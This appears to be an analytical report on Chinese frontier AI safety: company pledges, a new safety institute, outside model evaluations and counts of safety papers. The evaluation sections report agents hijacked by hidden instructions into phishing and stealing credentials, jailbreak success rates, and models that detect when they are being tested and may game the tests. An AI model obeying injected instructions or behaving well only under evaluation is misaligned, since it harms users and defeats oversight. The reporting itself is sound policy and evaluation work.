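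The two governments have since agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, where the test could take place. Trump and Xi reached the agreement at their September summit, and the White House used the term "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence for the dialogue, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Neither side agreed to slow AI development. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, but he is not a neutral source on China's position. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the two leaders took those positions in November. Xi risked little by calling for cooperation, because Trump had already ruled out its strongest form.

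The best public evidence for rejection came from Gao Wen, after Carnegie's study. Faisal reports that Gao told the Hong Kong forum on 2 December that China should not restrict AI development "simply because of one concern or another", and that regulation should make systems trustworthy instead of holding technology back. Gao was objecting to pacing itself, not to Amodei's remarks about the party. His position is also a reason to be careful about inferring policy from concern, since he was one of the first prominent Chinese scientists to write about catastrophe from AGI.

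Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in a 2025 journal article that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival and that the State Council should have the legal power to suspend their development. If the government adopted this power, it would be the kind of duty analysts have looked for since the plenum. Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers don't yet agree on whether the country needs a general AI law.

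## Safety pledges and a new safety institute, compared with conduct

No binding Chinese rule requires companies to test their models for frontier risk, but many of the largest companies have made voluntary promises about AI safety. Analysts disagree about what the companies meant by these promises. It is easier to check whether the companies have since done anything the law did not already require.

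### The pledge and the Seoul commitments

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The alliance is an industry body guided by the industry ministry, and it works closely with CAICT. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and a ByteDance subsidiary, but not Moonshot.

The companies promised to put someone in charge of AI safety and to set up teams to assess risks. They said they would have experts red-team each model before releasing or updating it. They also promised to protect their data and infrastructure, to tell the public what a model can and can't do, and to study the safety of newer applications such as agents and robots.

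Seven months earlier, 16 companies had agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Most were Western, but they included Samsung, Naver and the Chinese company Zhipu. MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025 along with Nvidia and Magic, bringing the total to 20.

| Subject | Chinese pledge | Seoul commitments |
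|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A named leader and specialised teams | Assigned roles, with enough resources |
| Testing | Red-teaming before release or update, with priority to general ability and to uses such as healthcare and finance | Red-teaming for "severe and novel threats", with risk assessment before release and, where appropriate, during training |
| Thresholds | "Realistic safety risk baselines", which each company defines | Levels of risk the company would find intolerable, with examples |
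| If a model is too dangerous | Nothing specific | In the extreme, don't develop or deploy it |
| Transparency | Disclose safety measures and the model's abilities, limits and risks | Publish a safety framework and report on how the company carries it out |
| Outside checks | General "oversight of all stakeholders" | Explain what part outsiders play, if any |
| Data and infrastructure | Encryption, checks for poisoned data, penetration tests, emergency response | Protection of unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders |
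| Open-source releases | "Appropriate safety measures" | No separate provision |
| Deadline | None | Framework due by the Paris summit of February 2025 |
| Penalties | None | None |

The Chinese companies promised more than the Seoul signatories on data, infrastructure and open-source releases. The biggest gap in their pledge is over what a company must do after bad test results. A company that had signed only the Chinese pledge could find that its model gives useful help with a pathogen, mention the risk in the documentation and release the model anyway, without clearly breaking the pledge. A Seoul signatory, by contrast, is supposed to decide beforehand how much help would be too much.

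### Singer and China Media Project on the wording

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) based his claim of "a surprising consensus" on similarities between the Chinese commitments and the Seoul commitments. Some of the wording is identical, and he thought the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one. China often launches a domestic version of an idea, in the party's own language, before it joins an international effort. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative about two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration.

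Singer conceded that the Chinese pledge lacks the red lines at the centre of the Seoul text. He suggested that red lines might have looked too restrictive while Beijing was trying to reassure companies after its crackdown on the technology industry. He described a consensus on "the need for safeguards", which companies could share while disagreeing about which dangers the safeguards were for.

China Media Project replied that "safety" probably meant the same thing in the pledge as in the chatbot standard, because ten companies were behind both. It added that two scientists who contributed to the standard had also written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan.

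The two scientists are an awkward example for China Media Project. If the same people can work on both political content and the dangers that worry foreign safety researchers, then helping to write the standard doesn't reveal which meaning of "safety" someone has in mind elsewhere. The same goes for companies. Zhipu signed both pledges and regularly sends people to international safety meetings, yet when China Media Project asked its model about Taiwan's democratisation, the response denied that it had happened.

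The text of the pledge fits neither reading very well. Most of it is about reliable products and secure computers. It does not mention socialist values, national unity or public opinion. The phrase about preventing "unauthorized outputs" in the English version comes from a passage about leaks of business secrets and private data, though it might sound like censorship. The pledge also does not mention weapons or catastrophe. The closest it comes to loss of control is a promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, in the same sentence as bias and discrimination.

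CAICT's follow-up gives Singer some support. Concordia AI reports that CAICT asked the signatories to send details of their safety teams and testing datasets by 15 March 2025. CAICT also encouraged them to share how they evaluate risk, and referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, two company documents about catastrophic risk. The organisers evidently knew the Western meaning of safety and wanted companies to consider it.

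China Media Project has a stronger case about what the pledge changed. Companies already had to test their chatbots with questions and assess the chatbots' risks before filing with the CAC. Since the pledge doesn't define safety, a company could count this work as red-teaming and claim to have kept its promise without testing for a frontier risk.

### What a signature can show

Signing required little of the companies, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they believe. An industry body close to the ministry organised the pledge, much of which described work that companies were already doing, and a large company that stayed out might have looked uncooperative. Executives could therefore have signed readily whether or not they took the risk of losing control of AI seriously.

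The signatures are better evidence of the companies' incentives. In the preamble, the companies call self-discipline "key to earning the trust of the global community", which matters to those that want foreign customers. The companies also have reasons to want a good safety record at home, whether or not they think their own models are dangerous. CAICT invites companies to register their models for safety assessments, then issues certificates and publicises the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

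Singer had a reason to think the pledge could affect future behaviour. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the same alliance produced recommendations and a joint pledge, which he says laid the foundation for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A voluntary pledge might therefore lead to regulation. So far, the alliance has followed this one with another set of commitments, on the safety of AI agents, which Concordia AI reports 13 companies signed in February 2026.

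### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, a group of Chinese experts who had warned about frontier AI risk for years launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at a side event of the Paris summit. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

Singer and colleagues based their Carnegie study of the association on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and party documents. They found a coalition of existing organisations, which Concordia AI lists as follows:

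- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, a second body under the industry ministry

Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had apparently competed to become the national institute, and with a coalition the government did not have to choose among them. The coalition's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. The inclusion of the industry development centre surprised the Carnegie researchers, because the centre had played little part in international AI policy. They suggest that it may be there to represent development interests.

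When Carnegie published the study in June 2025, the association appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. The British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Some of the association's members test models, but the association itself mainly represents China in international discussions.

The institute's relationship to the state was also unclear. Fu wrote that it was "established with government support" without saying which part of the government. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission later publicly confirmed this backing, which does not by itself give the institute authority to inspect companies' models.

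The association's founding document goes further than the companies' pledge. In English, it proposes red lines and "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence. The Chinese version also mentions red lines and catastrophic risks, but it calls only for early warning about such systems, without mentioning thresholds. The association's name also puts "safety" first in English but "development" first in Chinese.

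Singer and colleagues proposed the July 2025 AI conference in Shanghai as an early test of the association's influence. The test was how seriously top leaders would engage with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow. The association hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety. Concordia AI reports that the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned at the plenary that people could misuse AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

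At the plenary, CAICT and other members presented a revised pledge, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It adds commitments to cooperate internationally and to prevent the abuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", but drops the promise to study uncontrollable elements in agents and robots. The new text therefore covers misuse better but loss of control less well, and it still has no thresholds or deadlines. The English preamble now says that self-discipline helps win the trust of "the international community", while the Chinese refers to the trust of society, which suggests that the drafters wrote the two versions for different audiences.

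Later that year, the Carnegie researchers judged in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that the association had created "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system" and that, like China's AI safety community in general, it had taken little substantive action against global dangers. They were encouraged by the testing done by some of its members, especially the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

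DeepSeek's absence from the second round of commitments, which they called conspicuous and treated as a warning sign, is poor evidence that the company had lost interest. Research institutions launched the revised text, and CAICT's announcement of it contains no list of company signatories.

### Frameworks that companies have published

The Seoul promise to publish a frontier safety policy is easy to check because it had a deadline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies that had published one by December 2025. All 12 are among the 17 signatories from outside China. None of the three Chinese signatories is on the list, but neither are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

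Western companies are ahead in their published safety frameworks, but their lead in practice is harder to measure because publishing a framework doesn't prove that a company follows it. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, tracks these commitments. Its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rates Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented", but that rating relies on Anthropic's own answers to a survey. The institute's next review of the industry, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), found that the leading Western companies' frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits.

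Chinese companies may also test more than they publish. In 2025 DigiTimes relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its systems for frontier risks. The sources didn't reveal what DeepSeek had tested or when, and the company didn't comment. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore, said that American companies, by contrast, publish risk assessments partly to help with fundraising. If she is right, silence is weak evidence of indifference, but outsiders still can't judge the quality of unpublished tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited another Chinese company, Zhipu (known internationally as Z.ai), with sharing more about its evaluations than before.

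The most detailed Chinese framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia released during the 2025 conference, sets out how a developer should monitor and manage frontier risks. The two organisations applied it to Chinese and foreign models in Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the study behind Jack Clark's headline about China caring about the same risks. For each risk, they considered where the model is deployed, the source of the threat, and which of the model's abilities make the harm possible. The seven risk areas included cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, strategic deception, and AI research that runs without human control.

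Singer and his co-authors noted that the laboratory used testing software from the British AI safety institute. The framework is good evidence that researchers at a leading state-backed laboratory take these dangers seriously, but the laboratory can't make Alibaba or DeepSeek adopt the framework.

### A delayed release and a new department

Conduct is more convincing evidence of concern when a company gives something up. On 14 August 2026 Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the model's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It planned to use that time to test and strengthen its safeguards and to give selected security partners special access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

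Zhipu had deliberately created some of this danger by training the model to find vulnerabilities in controlled environments. The delay was also short, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Zhipu also used the model's hacking ability as a selling point, and TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) lists it among the improvements the company reported. Even so, a company that competes by giving models away quickly chose to wait, which is more than the Chinese pledge required. As a Seoul signatory, Zhipu should have said long before the launch what level of hacking ability it would consider intolerable.

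Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had also restricted the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. Since Moonshot wasn't one of the 17 signatories, the pledge probably doesn't explain this change. Models' growing hacking ability and the reputational damage from a serious attack would give any developer a reason to add such restrictions.

ByteDance announced the biggest organisational change the same month. Its AI research unit, Seed, is setting up a department called Alignment & Preparedness. Caixin's *字节跳动单独设立大模型安全部门 把控智能体风险* (2026) reports that the department will work on agent safety and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. ByteDance is recruiting ten researchers worldwide for the department and calls it a long-term investment, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026).

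Two months earlier, ByteDance had reportedly formed another department with "safety" in its remit. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), it grew out of a data team and mostly collects, cleans and generates training data. It therefore should not be counted among ByteDance's safety departments.

Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) cites a Chinese report that Seed will be the first frontier AI laboratory in China with a department dedicated to alignment and frontier risk. If that is true, none of the leading developers among the 17 companies that promised to set up specialised teams had created such a department almost two years later. They may have had smaller teams, or counted the staff who handle filing as their specialised teams.

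### Testing for biological risks

Remler said in June 2026 that no Chinese technical papers mention testing for biological risks. Taken literally, this was wrong, because the Shanghai AI Laboratory had published its tests for biological and chemical risks in July 2025. Concordia had also been monitoring both risks in models from 15 developers since its report for the third quarter of 2025, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*.

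The evidence against his statement has since become stronger. In *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (July 2026), He, Hu and colleagues described a model they built to draw dangerous biological answers out of other models. They combined these attacks with laboratory experiments, a much more demanding test than counting how often a chatbot refuses.

Concordia's report of May 2026 also counts somewhat against his claim that Chinese developers had done nothing about such risks. Its headline said that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. (It monitors developers worldwide, so the headline alone doesn't show how much of the improvement was Chinese.)

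Remler's statement is easier to defend if it covers only companies, because the clearest published tests for biological risk come from a state-backed laboratory and a social enterprise. Companies know their own models best and can examine them before release, so outside tests can only partly replace their own. ByteDance has now made biological risk part of a department's job, but it has not yet shown what the department will test or whether it will publish the results.

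## Tests of Chinese AI models

Outsiders can test Chinese open-weight models without waiting for the companies to do it. They can download a model, ask it a thousand questions and count the answers. Unlike company promises and regulations, the results measure how the model behaves. But they cover only one version of the model, on one set of questions, with whichever filters the tester left on.

Outside tests matter more because the companies publish few of their own. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results out by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run private tests, and the count includes models released before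 ChatGPT, when developers everywhere rarely published such results.

### Political questions in English and Chinese

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the standards institute of the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. In one test, it asked 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations in both English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI then checked the answers for Communist Party talking points that it considered inaccurate or misleading.

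NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The absolute rates were low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the rate for DeepSeek V3.1 at 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese. R1-0528, an update of DeepSeek's R1, did worse. In December 2025 CAISI still called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested, so the update was more censored than the original R1.

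That December, CAISI also tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 percent of the talking points, a share similar to R1-0528's. The share was only 7 percent in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions since September, and it warns against comparing the two sets of scores.

A score of 26 percent means that the model's answer to a question agreed, on average, with about a quarter of the talking points on CAISI's list, not that a quarter of the answers were propaganda. CAISI calls this censorship, but a model that declined to answer might repeat no talking points and so score well.

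The gap between languages also has at least two possible causes, and both would produce the same score. Moonshot may have trained the model to be careful with Chinese users, the ones the regulator worries about. Or the model may have picked up the party's phrasing from Chinese web pages, without anyone at Moonshot adding it.

China Media Project ran a much smaller test, asking GLM-4.5, Qwen3-235B and R1-0528 one question about Uyghur exchange programmes. Its researcher chose the question because the sample questions sold as a supplement to the chatbot standard treat Uyghur cultural preservation as a threat to national unity. The test included no American model for comparison, and one question isn't enough to calculate a rate. Still, two of the three models gave stock answers even in English, where CAISI found less censorship. At least one of the answers came through an outside hosting service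 rather than DeepSeek's own website, which suggests the bias is in the model and not in a filter on the site.

### Hijacked agents and dangerous requests

CAISI's other tests in September 2025 were about security rather than politics. An AI agent that handles someone's email also reads messages from strangers, who can hijack the agent by hiding instructions that it obeys instead of its user's. CAISI found that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were 12 times more likely to obey such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's refusals, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

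These figures are now old, and newer Chinese models have had more mixed results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that Zhipu, or Z.ai, released in June. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on it. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American models.

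GLM-5.2's safeguards seem to depend more on how a request sounds than on what the model is doing. CAISI sent it 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an obviously malicious purpose, and it refused most of them even when the testers added a jailbreak. CAISI also gave it ten longer tasks in which it had to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, without saying that the purpose was malicious, and it never refused.

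*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found the same weakness in Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no defenders, and its designers had planted a way in.

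| CAISI report | Models | Political answers | Agent hijacking | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Four times as many party narratives as US models | R1-0528 12 times likelier to obey | R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak; US models 8% |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | About 26% in Chinese, 7% in English | Not reported | Not reported |
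| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Not reported | No public attack worked | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but no exploit tasks |
| July 2026 (with UK AISI) | Kimi K3 | Not reported | Not reported | Did not refuse cyberattack tasks |

None of the three 2026 reports includes political questions. Someone who cites CAISI on the political bias of Chinese models is therefore citing results for models from 2025. (NIST's newest notices use the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently for the same body.)

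### Concordia's risk indices

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control in both Chinese and American models. It does not cover political content. In each area, Concordia scores a model's capability and safety separately and uses both scores to calculate a risk index. A model that has extensive knowledge of dangerous biology and rarely refuses to share it therefore ranks as riskier than a model with only one of these traits.

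Because of this design, a model's risk index can rise even while its safeguards improve, if its abilities grow faster. In the first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the highest index on record had risen over the year by 17 percent for chemical risks, 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks and 50 percent for loss of control. The country of origin explained only part of the pattern. According to *10 key insights*, Concordia's summary of the report, the GPT and Claude families stayed low, but Grok, also American, rose sharply in loss-of-control risk. Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biological risk. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell in every area except loss of control.

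Remler's figures showing that biology refusals fell from 96 to 7 percent across a ByteDance model series also come from this platform. The summary has no scores for individual ByteDance models, so the figures must come from the interactive platform or a later report.

A refusal rate should be reported with the question set used, because the rate can vary widely between sets. Concordia measured refusals with two sets of harmful biology questions. On SciKnowEval, 40 percent of models refused more than four-fifths of the questions. On SOSBench-Bio, only 15 percent of models refused that many, and 35 percent of models refused less than a fifth. A fall from 96 to 7 percent would be alarming if both figures came from the same set, but if they came from different sets, much of the fall could be due to the change of questions.

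Remler's explanation for the later recovery is that companies patched their models to raise published scores. This can be checked with questions the companies have never seen, since a patch aimed at a public test should help much less on them. CAISI keeps its biology questions private. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, so its safeguards probably aren't only a patch for public tests, but it still answered far more than the American models did. This is only one model, and it isn't from ByteDance, so the result doesn't settle whether Remler is right. CAISI also graded the answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy, so a confident wrong answer counts as a failure too.

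Concordia AI found in May 2026 that safety against loss of control had stagnated. This finding rests on weaker measurements than its finding that safeguards against misuse had improved. Testers can count refusals, but nobody can yet count how often a model escapes human control in ordinary use, so Concordia has used indirect measures. One is MASK, a test of whether a model is honest. In the 2025 report, only four models scored above 80 on it, and 30 percent scored below 50. Concordia reasonably argues that a dishonest model may misstate its abilities or intentions. If the 2026 report relied on similar tests, though, "stagnated" may mean that models have not become more honest, which is different from being no easier to switch off.

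Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026. In the headline of its August update, it reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The reported rise is compatible with the better safeguards of May, since the models also became much more capable. The new version may also use a new scale, so comparing "severalfold" with the rises of 17 to 50 percent from 2025 cannot show that danger is accelerating unless Concordia calculated both in the same way.

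### CAICT's unnamed models

CAICT also tests Chinese models and has found weaknesses in them. In July 2025 it released ratings of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. It rated one as a "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. According to Concordia AI's summary of CAICT's more detailed November report, people without expertise got working attack code from the models in 32.7 percent of attempts. The models refused fewer than 40 percent of requests that used more advanced tricks, and they resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

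Readers know which companies made the 15 models, but mostly not which model got which rating. Ding, who translated the report for ChinAI, found the tests intriguing and the anonymity frustrating. CAICT wrote, for example, that "a domestic reasoning large model" produced harmful content at a rate 200 percent higher when testers tried to induce it. The rate tripled, but CAICT didn't give the starting rate, so it could have gone from 1 percent to 3 or from 20 to 60. Companies sign up for CAICT's tests voluntarily, and fewer might do so if it published their failures by name.

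Because CAICT's results are anonymous, customers can't use them to choose a model, and readers can't tell whether a particular company has improved. The results are still useful as a check on CAISI, whose political leaders want American AI to win. CAICT is loyal to China, and it also found that Chinese models often help with malicious requests.

CAICT also tests for things that CAISI would not count as safety. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group examined the reasoning that DeepSeek R1 writes before it answers, and found that 6 percent of it touched on sensitive categories. CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk". It says that Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic law, policy and values, while foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions.

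### Why the scores are hard to compare

CAISI deliberately compared GLM-5.2 with American models under unequal conditions. It tested the safeguards of the American models as the public gets them, including any separate filters the companies run around the model. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers with no extra filters. This is the right way to test what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy, though it may understate the risk because a criminal could also remove the model's refusals. It is a less fair test of which company is more careful, because Zhipu may have filters on its own service, and CAISI says that tests of that service might give different results.

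Even the same agency can report different scores for one model. On a set of 41 software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent in CAISI's own July assessment and 24 percent in its joint report with the British two weeks later. The difference is unimportant in itself, but it is a reason not to base an argument on a gap of two or three points between models.

Scores also become outdated quickly. CAISI published its summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July 2026, and Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 four weeks later. Most of the alarming figures still cited, such as the 94 percent, come from tests of models that their makers have since replaced several times. Old open-weight models remain available, however, and a business that built a product on R1-0528 may still be running it.

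Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones depend on who runs the test. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested it and found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI's estimate uses a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the question with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then looks for the older American model with about the same ability.

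CAISI's estimate of eight months is more believable than the two-month figure, because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and used some that are not public, while DeepSeek chose which scores to report. If America can slow down by the length of its lead, as Amodei argues, an eight-month lead would allow a good deal of safety work, but a two-month lead would allow very little.

CAISI has an interest in the result too, because President Trump's AI plan requires it to evaluate Chinese models as part of a competition. Its findings have still been more balanced than that interest would suggest. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's best model cost more to use than a comparable American one, and in 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests.

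Models that can recognise tests are a newer problem for every tester. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lab Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when they are being evaluated. V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026), this awareness rose from almost nothing to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Some of the recent improvement in Chinese models' safety scores could therefore come from their getting better at spotting tests.

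### Threat or reason to share methods

Hawks can use nearly all of these results. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said that the 2025 evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". He took both the political bias and the weak security as reasons for customers to buy American. In a joint report on Chinese models published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the models' behaviour and security may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. This is a fair technical worry, because no test covers every situation, but it is also hard to refute, since a good score would prove little.

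Cooperation advocates mostly cite the findings of weak safeguards, as MacCarthy and Schonander did when they called for American and Chinese experts to compare testing methods. In November 2025, a committee of about 40 Chinese and foreign experts made a broader proposal at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. The committee called for shared evaluation tools and testing platforms that could give countries early warning of catastrophic risks. Concordia, which supports such work, noted that official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, so the proposal probably reflects the experts' views more than the leadership's. The political scores are of little use to these advocates because Chinese law requires the filtering, and exchanging methods won't change the law.

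Both camps are tempted to treat a score as evidence of motive. Remler read low biology refusal rates as a sign that Chinese developers don't care, and higher ones as a sign that they care about their scores, so no result could count in a developer's favour. A low refusal rate could come from indifference, haste, a shortage of safety staff or a belief that the model knows too little biology to be dangerous. Hijacking is the clearest case of a weakness that needn't reflect motive, because no developer gains from an agent that obeys strangers, and a Chinese company that uses DeepSeek is as exposed as an American one.

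## Counts of safety papers and surveys of opinion

Analysts can't tell from test scores whether developers care about safety, so they also look at what Chinese researchers choose to study and what scientists and the public say they fear. In his 2024 Carnegie Endowment article, Sheehan listed the growing number of research papers among the signs that China shares Western concerns about extreme risks.

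The most detailed counts come from Concordia AI. In its spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) counted an average of nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, up from 6 a month in the seven months before that. Concordia's 2026 edition, published on 14 July, counted around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

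### How to count a safety paper

Concordia collected both published papers and preprints, which researchers post online before a journal or conference has accepted them. Counting only published papers would give a smaller total that lagged by months. Outside collaborators helped Concordia compile its list, so part of any increase in the count could come from better searching.

The next step is to decide what counts as frontier safety. For the 2024 report, Concordia included only papers about large models or about AI models for scientific research. It left out papers on military weapons and on protecting model weights and data from theft, but kept those on jailbreaks, watermarks and deepfake detection. Someone who cares only about weapons and loss of control would remove many of the papers Concordia kept and get a lower total.

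The rule about large models also affects the trend. A university group that studied small models in 2023 and large ones in 2025 would enter the count without doing any more safety research than before. Zhou, Ng and Tse acknowledge that the rule excludes many relevant papers, and it partly explains why they found so little work on interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

A paper's description of itself is an unreliable guide to whether it is safety research. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, presents the lab's SafeWork research as building safety into models from the start. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three leading researchers, says that the main SafeWork model was trained in much the same way as other frontier models. Some of the other SafeWork research is about using computing power efficiently. A count based on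 titles would probably include all the SafeWork research.

A count of Chinese safety papers also depends on which papers are considered Chinese. Concordia required a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors". Its 2024 list of key research groups included Microsoft Research Asia, which an American company owns, and a ByteDance group whose safety researchers worked in the United States. Both choices are defensible, but a reader interested in Chinese companies might exclude Microsoft Research Asia, and one interested in what Beijing can influence might exclude the ByteDance group.

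This choice matters because some papers have authors both inside and outside China. International collaborations made up 29.9 percent of the AI papers in a study covered by Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026). If the same share applied to Concordia's 57 papers, counting only those written entirely by authors at Chinese institutions would cut the total to about 40.

Concordia published its 2024 list of papers, so a sceptic can apply stricter rules to it and see how much of the growth remains. Comparing the 2024 figure with the 2026 one is riskier, because the nearly fourfold rise from 15 papers a month to 57 reflects real growth only if Concordia used the same rules both times.

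### One increase measured three ways

The rise from 36 to 57 papers in ten months is an increase of 58 percent. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, rounds it to 60 percent and calls the growth substantial. Whether it shows growing interest in safety depends on how the volume of other AI research changed over the same period.

China leads the world in the number of AI publications and citations, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. If Chinese researchers publish more on every AI topic, they will publish more on safety too, even if nobody has become more worried about it. The table uses Concordia's count and invented round numbers for everything else.

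| Measure | June 2025 | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese frontier safety papers (Concordia) | about 36 | 57 | up 58% |
| All Chinese AI papers (invented) | 5,000 | 6,000 | up 20% |
| Safety papers as a share of Chinese AI papers | 0.72% | 0.95% | up 32% |
| Safety papers from other countries (invented) | 100 | 180 | up 80% |
| China's share of the world's safety papers | 26% | 24% | down about 2 points |

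These numbers support both a cooperation advocate who says that Chinese safety research grew by more than half and a hawk who says that China was falling behind the rest of the world. A fair comparison would require counting other countries' papers by Concordia's rules, since a looser definition of safety for those papers would make China look worse than it is.

Researchers tend to post papers around conference deadlines, so monthly counts can vary widely for reasons unrelated to safety. The averages in the 2024 report, the first over seven months and the second over six, are therefore a better basis for a trend than two single months would be.

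Another possible explanation is that researchers are following popular topics. The study covered by Caixin found that research in mainland China was more concentrated on popular topics than research elsewhere. Agents and large models are popular now, and some of the people writing about their safety may change subjects when other topics become popular.

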